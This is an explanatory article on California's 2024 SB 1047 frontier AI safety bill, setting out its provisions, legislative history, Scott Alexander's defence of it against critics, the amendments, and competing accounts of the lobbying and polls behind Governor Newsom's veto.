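# Scott Alexander on California's SB 1047: his case for the AI safety bill and his reading of its veto

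## What was SB 1047, and what did Scott Alexander write about it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models, to reduce the risk of disasters such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on power grids. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

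Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, defended the bill in two long posts. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, from May 2024, he answered objections to it. In *SB 1047: Our Side Of The Story*, from 10 October, he gave the supporters' account of the political fight and attacked the veto.

Alexander belongs to two overlapping communities. The rationalists grew up around the web forum LessWrong and share an interest in reasoning well under uncertainty. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people in both camps think that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they held that view long before chatbots existed. By Alexander's account, their worry in 2010 was a runaway superintelligence, and nearer dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism came into focus later. His own interest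 is of long standing too. Scene Wiki's *Anthropic*, a machine-made index page, lists 46 posts on his blog that mention the AI company Anthropic, from December 2021 onwards. One has the title *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*

### What the bill required

The text that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual measure of training computation) and used computation that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning (further training) a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and whoever did the fine-tuning became a developer with their own duties. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds each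 year, while the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation. In May, Alexander explained the 10^26 threshold to his readers by saying that GPT-4 fell below it and GPT-5 probably would not.

Developers also had duties towards "covered model derivatives", which were plain copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with fine-tuning too light to make a new covered model. Read literally, the clause on light fine-tuning covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. A model with cheaper fine-tuning was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative, which was probably not what the drafters meant.

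All these duties concerned "critical harms", of which the bill had four kinds:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
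- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Alexander's May summary, based on an earlier version of the bill, lists only the first three. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded and patient attackers such as foreign states. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the model and any derivatives under its control. Finally, it had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modification by others, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, show the full version to the state's attorney general on request, put senior staff in charge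 of compliance, and review the document every year.

Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill did not create a licensing system, so no official had to approve a model before its release.

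The bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general.

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's enforcement clause. The civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for any later violation, if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that meant up to about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

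The whistleblower section applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or punish them for it. Employees could also report any AI model, even one too small for the bill's other duties, if they reasonably believed it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees.

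The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what the work was for. These rules covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Alexander skipped these provisions in the May post because, he said, nobody had expressed much of an opinion about them. But according to *Main insights from the SB-1047 documentary* (2025), a LessWrong post, the customer checks worried Amazon, which sells cloud computing and is a large investor in Anthropic.

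A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. The bill also called for a 14-member consortium to draw up a framework by 2026 for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature funded the work in a later budget. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, described the bill as establishing the cluster itself.

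### Sponsors and timeline

In California a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. Wiener's office listed three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Alexander described each in his October post. The Center for AI Safety is AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's organisation, and Alexander supposed that it had supplied technical expertise. Teenagers founded Encode Justice to give young people a voice on AI. He called the economic group "a generic progressive nonprofit" and said the CalCompute cluster was its idea. In May he had guessed that the cluster came out of a bargain with some other interest group, and in October he still knew only that "someone made some kind of deal".

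Wiener was discussing AI safety by March 2023, according to the LessWrong post on the documentary. That year he introduced SB 294, which his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* presented as a framework for testing advanced models and disclosing their risks. Data Center Dynamics' *California senator introduces bill to ensure safe development of large AI systems* calls SB 294 an "intent bill", meaning it needed more development before it could go forward. SB 1047 was the developed version. The dates and votes below come from the legislative history on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

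| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
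| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Legislators amended the bill ten times. Opposition in the Senate grew over the same period, from one no vote in May to nine in August. Newsom had until 30 September to decide, as Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) noted, and he vetoed the bill a day before that deadline. An override requires two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

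Alexander gives the final votes as 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. Wiener's office announced the same figures at the time, giving the Senate count in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Press counts varied, though not enough to affect the outcome. Axios' *California AI bill heads to governor's desk* (2024) also had 29–9 for the Senate, while the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) had 41–9 for the Assembly. The most likely reason is that California legislators can change or add votes after the roll call. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 28 August records several such changes on other bills, including one member's switch from aye to no. A single switch like that would turn 49–15 into 48–16.

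### The posts

Alexander's May post arose from a sudden dispute over the bill. In the Asterisk magazine article *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that the bill had drawn little notice until a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack. In his long FAQ, *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), he traced the anger to a disputed claim that the legislature had fast-tracked the bill. Alexander links to that FAQ, dated 2 May, and describes the state Senate as still considering the bill, so his post dates from between 2 May and the Senate's vote on 21 May.

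Alexander says he was sceptical of the bill at first, since he distrusts most of what California's legislature does, and that Mowshowitz's closer reading changed his mind. In the post he summarises the bill, sorts the objections into "dumb" and reasonable ones, answers both, and endorses the bill. He also offers to bet that no big AI company would leave California if the bill passed, that Meta would keep releasing its models openly in the near term, and that compliance would not take up a large share of company budgets.

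Alexander's post is a largely second-hand opinion piece. He had read the bill and quotes it, but the framing comes from Mowshowitz, a fellow rationalist who shares his fears about AI. Alexander found the bill ambiguous on one important point, whether a company must be able to shut down copies it has already given away, and relied on Asterisk, which had asked Wiener's office what the wording meant. Mowshowitz was more guarded than Alexander, and in the FAQ he called the bill a good-faith effort that might have loopholes and might also overreach. A strength of Alexander's post is that anyone could check it, and he told readers to compare the critics' claims with the bill itself.

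Alexander returned to the bill briefly in September. In his links post of the 12th, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *SB 1047*, he welcomed Elon Musk, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the previously sceptical Anthropic as new supporters. He also made fun of the argument that the bill was a plot by established companies against newcomers, since OpenAI, the biggest of those companies, opposed it. A week later, in the third notice of Open Thread 347, one of the blog's regular discussion posts, he told readers that Newsom was reportedly considering a veto and linked to instructions for anyone who wanted to "let him know your opinion". He did not say which opinion to send, though regular readers already knew his view.

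The long post of 10 October takes the supporters' side in its title, and near the top Alexander says that nearly everything in it comes from anonymous people in the pro-bill camp who wanted to tell their story. It is useful evidence of what supporters believed had happened, but much weaker evidence of what their opponents were thinking or why Newsom acted as he did, because the reader cannot tell who is speaking or how they would know. Parts of it do rest on public material, such as press reports, a poll and share prices. Alexander also had to correct one exaggerated claim. He originally wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity in an AI company to avoid a conflict of interest. After readers objected, he added a note saying that Hendrycks had divested from a safety company in which his stake was worth far less, and that Hendrycks says he turned down $20 million in equity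 from Musk's xAI.

Alexander writes that someone once asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way, and months later she heard that the senator had taken it to heart and was thinking about how he could help. Alexander presents this as part of the bill's origin, but he concedes that it wasn't entirely her doing and quotes the New York Times, which traced Wiener's idea to "A.I. salons" he had attended in San Francisco. It is hard to judge how much her pitch mattered, but the anecdote shows how few steps separated the bill's author from Alexander's social circle.

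Alexander's last substantial comment on the bill came on 24 October, in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, about a gathering of people who study how to speed up economic and technical progress. He learned at a session on SB 1047 that the bill's reach had not depended on the big AI companies being based in California. Any large state can set rules for products sold to its residents, and companies almost always comply because they do not want to lose the market. The Supreme Court had upheld this for Proposition 12, a California law on the treatment of farm animals that mostly affects pig farmers in other states. New York or Texas could therefore have passed the same bill. In May, Alexander had explained the bill's reach by where the companies were based, and had joked that a firm selling dangerous AI could set up in another state. He now concluded that companies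 would have gained nothing by leaving California, and that the warnings of an exodus had been even more deceptive than he had thought.

In the same session, Alexander heard a claim that California's legislature passes almost any bill and leaves it to the governor to say no, because its members are busy and hate to disappoint people. The lobbyists in the room disagreed vehemently about whether this was true. If it is even half true, the bill's majorities in August are weak evidence that legislators were convinced. Two weeks earlier, Alexander had counted those majorities among his reasons for optimism.

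## How did he answer the objections to the bill, and do the answers hold up?

Alexander distrusted California's legislature, so he was at first inclined to believe warnings on Twitter that SB 1047 would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. By the time he wrote his May post on Astral Codex Ten, Mowshowitz had persuaded him that the bill had sounded bad only because its critics misdescribed it. Most of his defence therefore consists of claims about what the bill's text required.

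Alexander wrote about either the 30 April or the 16 May version of the bill, which was amended five more times after that. His most useful opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, wrote his main reply about an earlier version, in response to Mowshowitz. But Alexander adopted most of Mowshowitz's arguments, so Ball's replies apply to him too.

In the spring versions, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model had no "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to help cause one of the critical harms. The drafters first called this a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". Developers could claim it before training, or afterwards based on test results. Developers who could not claim it had to meet all the duties, some of them before training began.

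### The four "dumb" objections

The most prominent objection was that SB 1047 banned open-weight models, because it required developers to be able to shut a model down and they can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. Alexander answered that the requirement covered only copies in the company's possession. The definition he relied on referred to computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which he admitted in a footnote was a little ambiguous. The wording was more ambiguous than that, since "a person" could mean anyone, including the stranger. Wiener's office had confirmed the narrow meaning, so Alexander was right about the bill's intention but too confident that its text was explicit.

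Ball had a better argument, which did not depend on the shutdown clause. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he conceded that he should have said the bill threatened new open-source *foundation* models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. He expected the duties on whoever trained such a model to make open release impractical, and the freedom to modify models matters little if nobody releases any. The May text partly supports him. Before releasing a model without the exemption, a developer had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using it, or a modified version of it, to cause a critical harm. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so the only sure way to comply was to release models that lacked the dangerous ability. As Alexander said, that was a light burden for the models of 2024, but Ball was worried about later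 ones.

The next objection was that individuals and small startups could no longer afford to tinker with open models. Alexander replied that only companies training giant models had duties, and that once Meta had tested and released a new model, others could retrain it however they liked without further tests. The bill exempted "derivative" models from most duties, but it did not count any "entirely independently trained" model as derivative. Ball found this ambiguous because someone who fine-tunes Meta's Llama trains it independently of Meta but does not end up with an independent model. He then accepted Mowshowitz's friendlier reading for the sake of argument. That was the natural reading, and Alexander's answer holds for ordinary tinkerers in every later version of the bill too.

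Alexander's answer on cost is harder to check. He wrote that all the big companies except Meta already ran similar tests, and that training a GPT-5-level model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the safety testing would probably add less than 1 percent. On a $200 million training run, that would be under $2 million. He doesn't explain how he got the figure, and it covers only testing. The bill's security duties, which Alexander lists first among its demands, could easily cost more than the tests. Later amendments also added compulsory outside audits.

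Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from a technology trade group, raises a different cost problem. It quotes the group's lawyer, Jess Miers, as saying that new developers would have to pay for compliance and monitoring long before they knew whether their product was viable. Her point about timing is fair, but a company about to spend $100 million on computing is already taking a much larger risk of the same sort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for the June hearing, agreed with Alexander, calling the requirements "not onerous" and broadly in line with what developers already claimed to do.

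The last of the four concerned perjury. A senior officer had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying, and any claim to the exemption was made under the same penalty. Ball wrote that a developer who wrongly called a model safe risked four years in jail. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had to guarantee first, under threat of prison, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

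Alexander replied that perjury means lying deliberately, which is hard to prove, and that prosecutors rarely pursue it. As a doctor, he often signs forms under penalty of perjury, such as medical leave forms, and a wrong diagnosis does not send him to jail. This is his strongest answer, and Ball partly conceded the point when he wondered how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony". The May text also protected honest mistakes about the exemption if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full duties.

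### The objections he took seriously

Alexander was more patient with the objection that nobody can prove an AI model safe, which he credited to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. He agreed that this was literally true. But, again following Mowshowitz, he said the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance", which in practice would mean running the tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already ran, or those recommended by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Many models had passed earlier versions of METR's tests.

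Alexander was only half right about the wording. In mid-May, a developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance, but the exemption was stricter and required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The 5 June text replaced this phrase with reasonable assurance, which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". This change made the bill match Alexander's description a few weeks after he gave it.

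His evidence from past tests also has a gap. The models that passed were too weak to do much harm, and it is far easier to show that a weak model cannot help build a weapon than to show that a capable one will always refuse. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that nobody yet knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems, and that this had been tolerable only because models at GPT-4's level lacked the dangerous abilities. It concludes that developers should be liable for a catastrophe even if the state cannot show that their safety plan was inadequate.

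Alexander conceded more to critics on the training rules. The May text required developers not to start training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. He thought this made less sense than the other rules, because a company can test a model only once it exists, and he suspected it was a catch-all that would let officials get angry after any disaster. He wanted it clarified. Mowshowitz had earlier denied that the bill required any precautions before training, and Ball refuted him by quoting the list of duties that applied before training began.

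He also accepted that modified models raised a problem for the original developer. He assumed outsiders could change a released model's character but not its fundamental intelligence, so a company could safely release a model it had shown was too dumb to make nuclear weapons. But someone with tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing could keep training the model until it became dangerous, and the bill was vague about who would then be responsible. Alexander thought a judge would throw out a case against the original developer, but that the bill should explicitly rule out such cases.

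On three further points he granted that the drafting was loose and mostly defended it anyway:

- The spring versions also covered models that matched a 10^26 FLOP model on unnamed benchmarks. Companies can game any named benchmark, he replied, so guidance from officials and the judgement of a court were the only workable way to decide.
- A limit of 10^26 FLOP might catch academics and small startups in thirty years' time. He did not want a limit that rose automatically with computing power, because it would eventually rise past whatever level was truly dangerous. He hoped that legislators would update it, as they had updated California's original minimum wage of $0.15 an hour.
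- The line for cyberattacks was vague. If GPT-4 writes a phishing email and the stolen password lets someone blow up a power plant, has the AI committed a cyberattack? Alexander wished the law were clearer but said that laws are never as exact as computer code.

Ball had used nearly the same phishing example, with a wastewater plant as the target, and concluded that the bill would "quite possibly" cover it. He left out the May text's requirement that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A routine phishing email would probably not meet that requirement. He also put the damage from autonomous crime in the tens of millions of dollars, when the threshold was $500 million.

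Alexander agreed that the bill would eventually stop the open release of the most capable models. Once a model can help build a nuclear weapon, safety training will not make it safe to release, because any user can undo the training. His response was "Sounds . . . good?" He added that by then the power company might have better AI to defend the grid, in which case the open model could no longer damage it and might be legal after all. He and Ball disagree here more about values and timing than about the bill's text. Ball does not share Alexander's fears of AI catastrophe, so he sees little benefit in giving up open models.

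Alexander had the most trouble answering the objection that courts might stretch the law. He had just discussed a book in which the political writer Richard Hanania argues that courts turned a well-bounded Civil Rights Act into something much stronger than anyone had wanted. Alexander admitted that the same could happen to SB 1047, and that the bill could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it. He could only reply that it was better written than most laws and clearer than the rules for medicine or aerospace.

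That is a weak defence, and Ball's argument in Hyperdimensional is stronger. Mowshowitz had argued that critics wrongly imagine officials enforcing every law to the letter. Ball answered that anyone who has tried to build a nuclear power plant in America knows how literally officials can enforce the rules, and that where they do use discretion, the outcome depends on who is using it. He added that agencies had spent two decades stretching old laws as far as they would go, and that going to court to find out what a law means costs money, which hurts a young company more than an old one. None of this shows that SB 1047 would have gone wrong, but Alexander's answer relied on a guess that sensible people would write the guidance.

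### What the amendments changed

Legislators rewrote almost every clause that Alexander had been asked about.

| Provision | Mid-May | After the June amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Copies held by "a person" | Modified copies count only if the developer controls them | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| False certification | Perjury | Perjury | No perjury clause |
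| Standard for safety | Reasonable assurance; stricter for the exemption | Reasonable assurance; no exemption | Reasonable care |
| Risky training | Developer must refrain from starting | Ban applies to use and release instead | Same |
| Fine-tuning by others | No size limit for derivatives | Fine-tuner takes over at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Same, if it also costs over $10 million |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Division kept, under a five-member board | Existing agency, with a nine-member board |

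An amendment does not prove that the complaint behind it was sound, since legislators also change bills to win votes. The complaint about perjury is the clearest example. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists it among four major false claims about the bill, and adds that legislators made changes to accommodate opposition that some of these claims had stirred up. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says that the new "statements of compliance" fell under existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. Lying to the state would still have been illegal, so supporters lost almost nothing by making this small concession to opponents.

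The Assembly committee's views on drafting carry more weight, because it supported the bill and still agreed with some of the complaints. The committee was confused by the requirement that developers judge a model before it existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent frontier training. The Chamber exaggerated, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model by meeting the full duties. But the committee abolished the exemption and replaced the clause on risky training, as Alexander had hoped someone would. In August legislators also let developers record their specific tests before release instead of before training. Ball's underlying complaint still applied, because even the final bill imposed duties before training started.

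The shutdown clause took several attempts to draft. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the early June fix, which excluded models released under certain licences, as a response to open-source developers. The Chamber of Commerce found the new wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and it was right, because the exclusion depended on whether the licensor had granted the licence "on a discretionary basis". The committee then replaced it with a simple test of control.

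Modified models were the hardest problem, and the committee's analysis undercut Alexander's distinction between a model's character and its intelligence. On 5 June legislators made the original developer responsible for any version modified with less than 25 percent of the original computing, a threshold the committee replaced with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee so much. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), while OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, a ratio of 65 million to one. A small amount of fine-tuning may not make a model more intelligent, but it can stop the model refusing dangerous requests, and the developer of an open-weight model has no way to restore those refusals.

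The August amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which eased the problem but didn't solve it. If computing cost $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the price at which a 10^26 run costs $100 million, reaching the other threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million, so the $10 million minimum would have made little difference at first. It would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the final bill as leaving the original developer responsible for everything below the threshold, which fits the drafters' apparent purpose better than their wording. Calvin notes that the developer had one real protection, since it would be liable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". If a terrorist could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable.

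The changes to the computing threshold answered one objection but created the problem Alexander had warned about. From 5 June, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train and exceed 10^26 FLOP to be covered, so cheap future models would be exempt. But computing gets cheaper whether or not models are safe, and the committee acknowledged that the legislature would have to act again if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million.

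Abolishing the Frontier Model Division changed less than it seemed to, because an existing agency took over its power to reset the thresholds and gained the power to make binding rules for auditors. The amendments also did little to address worries about activist courts. AGORA's copy of the final text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), includes an instruction that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

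In October Alexander complained that supporters had "watered down SB 1047 pretty hard" and got nothing for it. The changes did weaken the penalties and the legal standard. But several of them fixed faults he had pointed out, and adding compulsory audits and ending the exemption made the bill stricter.

### The stock-market test

In his October post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also used stock prices to answer the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. If investors had believed the claim, the veto should have sent AI stocks up. He looked at the chip designer Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, and Microsoft. On average they rose about 0.5 percent, and so did the NASDAQ.

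Some readers objected that investors had already priced in the veto. Alexander replied that they could have done so only in part, because the bill still had a 33 percent chance on a prediction market the day before. If the law would have destroyed 10 percent of a company's value, a one-in-three chance of it should already have lowered the share price by about 3.3 percent, and the veto should then have raised the price by about 3.4 percent. A rise of that size across four huge companies would have been hard to miss, but they did not outperform the index. For the damage to have been that large, unrelated bad news would have had to cancel almost exactly the same amount on the same day.

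So the test is decent evidence against large damage to these four firms, but it cannot detect small damage. A law that cut their value by 1 percent should have produced a rise of only about 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from the ordinary daily movement of share prices. For a company worth $3 trillion, that 1 percent is $30 billion, far more than anyone's estimate of the cost of safety tests and audits. The test is also weaker because it leaves out Meta, the big American developer most committed to open weights, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public shares at the time.

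Alexander used Nvidia's stock to test whether the bill threatened startups, which buy its chips. If it had, the veto should have helped Nvidia, yet Nvidia rose less than the NASDAQ. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia's largest customers were the big technology companies, and with its chips in short supply, they could have bought much of what failing startups did not. A law could also discourage people from founding companies without visibly affecting Nvidia's sales. And investors may have expected California or Congress to pass something similar soon, in which case the veto removed only part of the threat.

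Alexander argued that one state's law can move the market, citing a claim by two online commentators that Uber's shares rose 35 percent when California's voters exempted it from strict rules on gig workers. He gives no period for the rise, but Uber gained about 15 percent the day after the November 2020 vote on Proposition 22, so the 35 percent must cover a longer stretch. The presidential election was held the same day, and its result was also moving the whole market, so a fair comparison with his one-day figure for AI stocks would use 15 percent or somewhat less. That is still a large jump, but Uber faced a cost on every ride in California, while most of the cost of SB 1047 would have come once per model or once per year.

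## How did he explain the opposition campaign and the veto?

In his October post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander blames the veto on a few rich investors to whom he believes Newsom owed favours. Most of the online discussion was about the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Alexander calls its campaign "especially public-facing, confrontational, and dishonest", but he suspects that other opponents had more political clout. He puts the investor Ron Conway first among them, followed by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

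### Who fought the bill

The charge of dishonesty comes mostly from the bill's supporters. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an editorial in an AI newsletter, accuses a16z of making several false claims about the bill and Y Combinator of falsely warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the bill full-time for nearly three months, co-wrote an article that calls a16z's campaign "as misleading as it gets" (listed in Obsolete's *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*). Alexander says in a footnote that Lovely is an effective altruist. But anyone can check the opponents' claims against the bill, and Brookings also found several of them false.

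Alexander may underrate a16z's influence. Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that the firm had reportedly hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to press Newsom for a veto. Newsom broke his own COVID rules at Kinney's birthday dinner. Alexander brings up the dinner because it set off the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, which Conway helped to defeat, but he doesn't mention Kinney or his work for a16z. Andrew Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) also gives a16z a large part in the bill's defeat. Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and opposed the bill, thanked Martin Casado of a16z first among those who had beaten it. He also named Tan and a16z's co-founder Marc Andreessen, but not Conway or Hoffman. Ng may have known more about the public campaign than about private calls to the governor.

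Alexander also says little about the opponents in Congress other than Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, a day before Pelosi announced her opposition. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised their letter. Before a key vote, she also urged state lawmakers to reject the bill, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Lovely looked at the 20 largest career contributors to Lofgren and two of her co-signers, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, and found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. All three represent parts of Silicon Valley, so they would have received tech money and heard the industry's complaints in any case.

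Alexander says only that Meta opposed the bill and doesn't describe its part in the campaign, although its open-weight models gave it a lot to lose. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that money also covered dozens of other policies.

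Dean Ball had already given the opposite account before the vote, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He listed hundreds of academics, most startup founders, venture investors and Big Tech as opponents of the bill, and described its supporters as a small, well-funded clique. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist causes. Open Philanthropy had also given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. Ball predicted that if SB 1047 failed, its supporters would blame "shadowy billionaires". He was right about that, but he exaggerated in saying that nearly everyone outside effective altruism opposed the bill, since the actors' union and Elon Musk supported it.

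### Did the companies' opposition disprove regulatory capture?

Many critics called the bill a Trojan horse, a plan by the big AI companies to shut out their rivals through regulation. Alexander replies that OpenAI, Meta and Google all proved these critics "exactly wrong" by opposing it. This is a convincing answer to the charge that the companies were secretly behind the bill.

But a company can oppose a rule that would still strengthen its position. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. OpenAI lobbies against it to avoid paying. If the rule passes anyway, a new competitor may be unable to pay, leaving OpenAI with fewer rivals. The companies' opposition is therefore weak evidence about whether SB 1047 would have entrenched them.

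The $100 million threshold is better evidence, because a rival that trained cheaper models would have had no such costs. The bill could still have hurt small companies indirectly. Many startups build on Meta's free models, and if the bill had discouraged Meta from releasing more, those startups might have had to buy access from OpenAI or Google. The investors who claimed to speak for small companies had mixed interests. As The American Prospect pointed out, a16z and Y Combinator both held stakes in OpenAI, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

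The law professor Kevin Frazier worried about another kind of capture. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had shaped the debate and the bill. Frazier complained that Wiener had treated mild criticism from OpenAI as proof that the bill was good. He said that if companies' approval is the test of a law, they will always find a reason to object.

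OpenAI (2024) formally objected in its letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate advanced AI. Yet it backed another California bill that summer, on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to every state law on AI.

Alexander overstates Anthropic's support when he says the company "dithered" and then "ultimately came out in support". In its first letter, Anthropic's position was "support if amended", which Ball calls California's polite way of saying "oppose". Its main objection was to "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to act against a company before its model had hurt anyone. After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said publicly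 that this second letter was not an endorsement. The letter still helped Alexander's side, because a leading developer was saying that it could accept the bill.

### The polls

Alexander calls the average Californian the bill's most important supporter. He contrasts a biased poll from opponents with a fair one that both sides worded together.

| | Poll promoted by opponents | Jointly worded poll |
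|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision | The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), with Dean Ball |
| Dates in 2024 | 9–12 August | 13–14 September |
| Likely voters, all online | 1,005 | 1,018 |
| Margin of error | ±3.1 points | ±3.5 points |
| For the bill | 28% | 62% |
| Against the bill | 46% | 25% |

Alexander is right about the first poll, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. Rosenblatt (2024) began *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* by telling people that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then described SB 1047 as a law that might drive companies away and under which small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". He gave no argument in its favour. The Chamber told Lovely that the question came from the bill's language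 on penalties, but the bill applied to companies that spend $100 million on training a model, which are not small startups.

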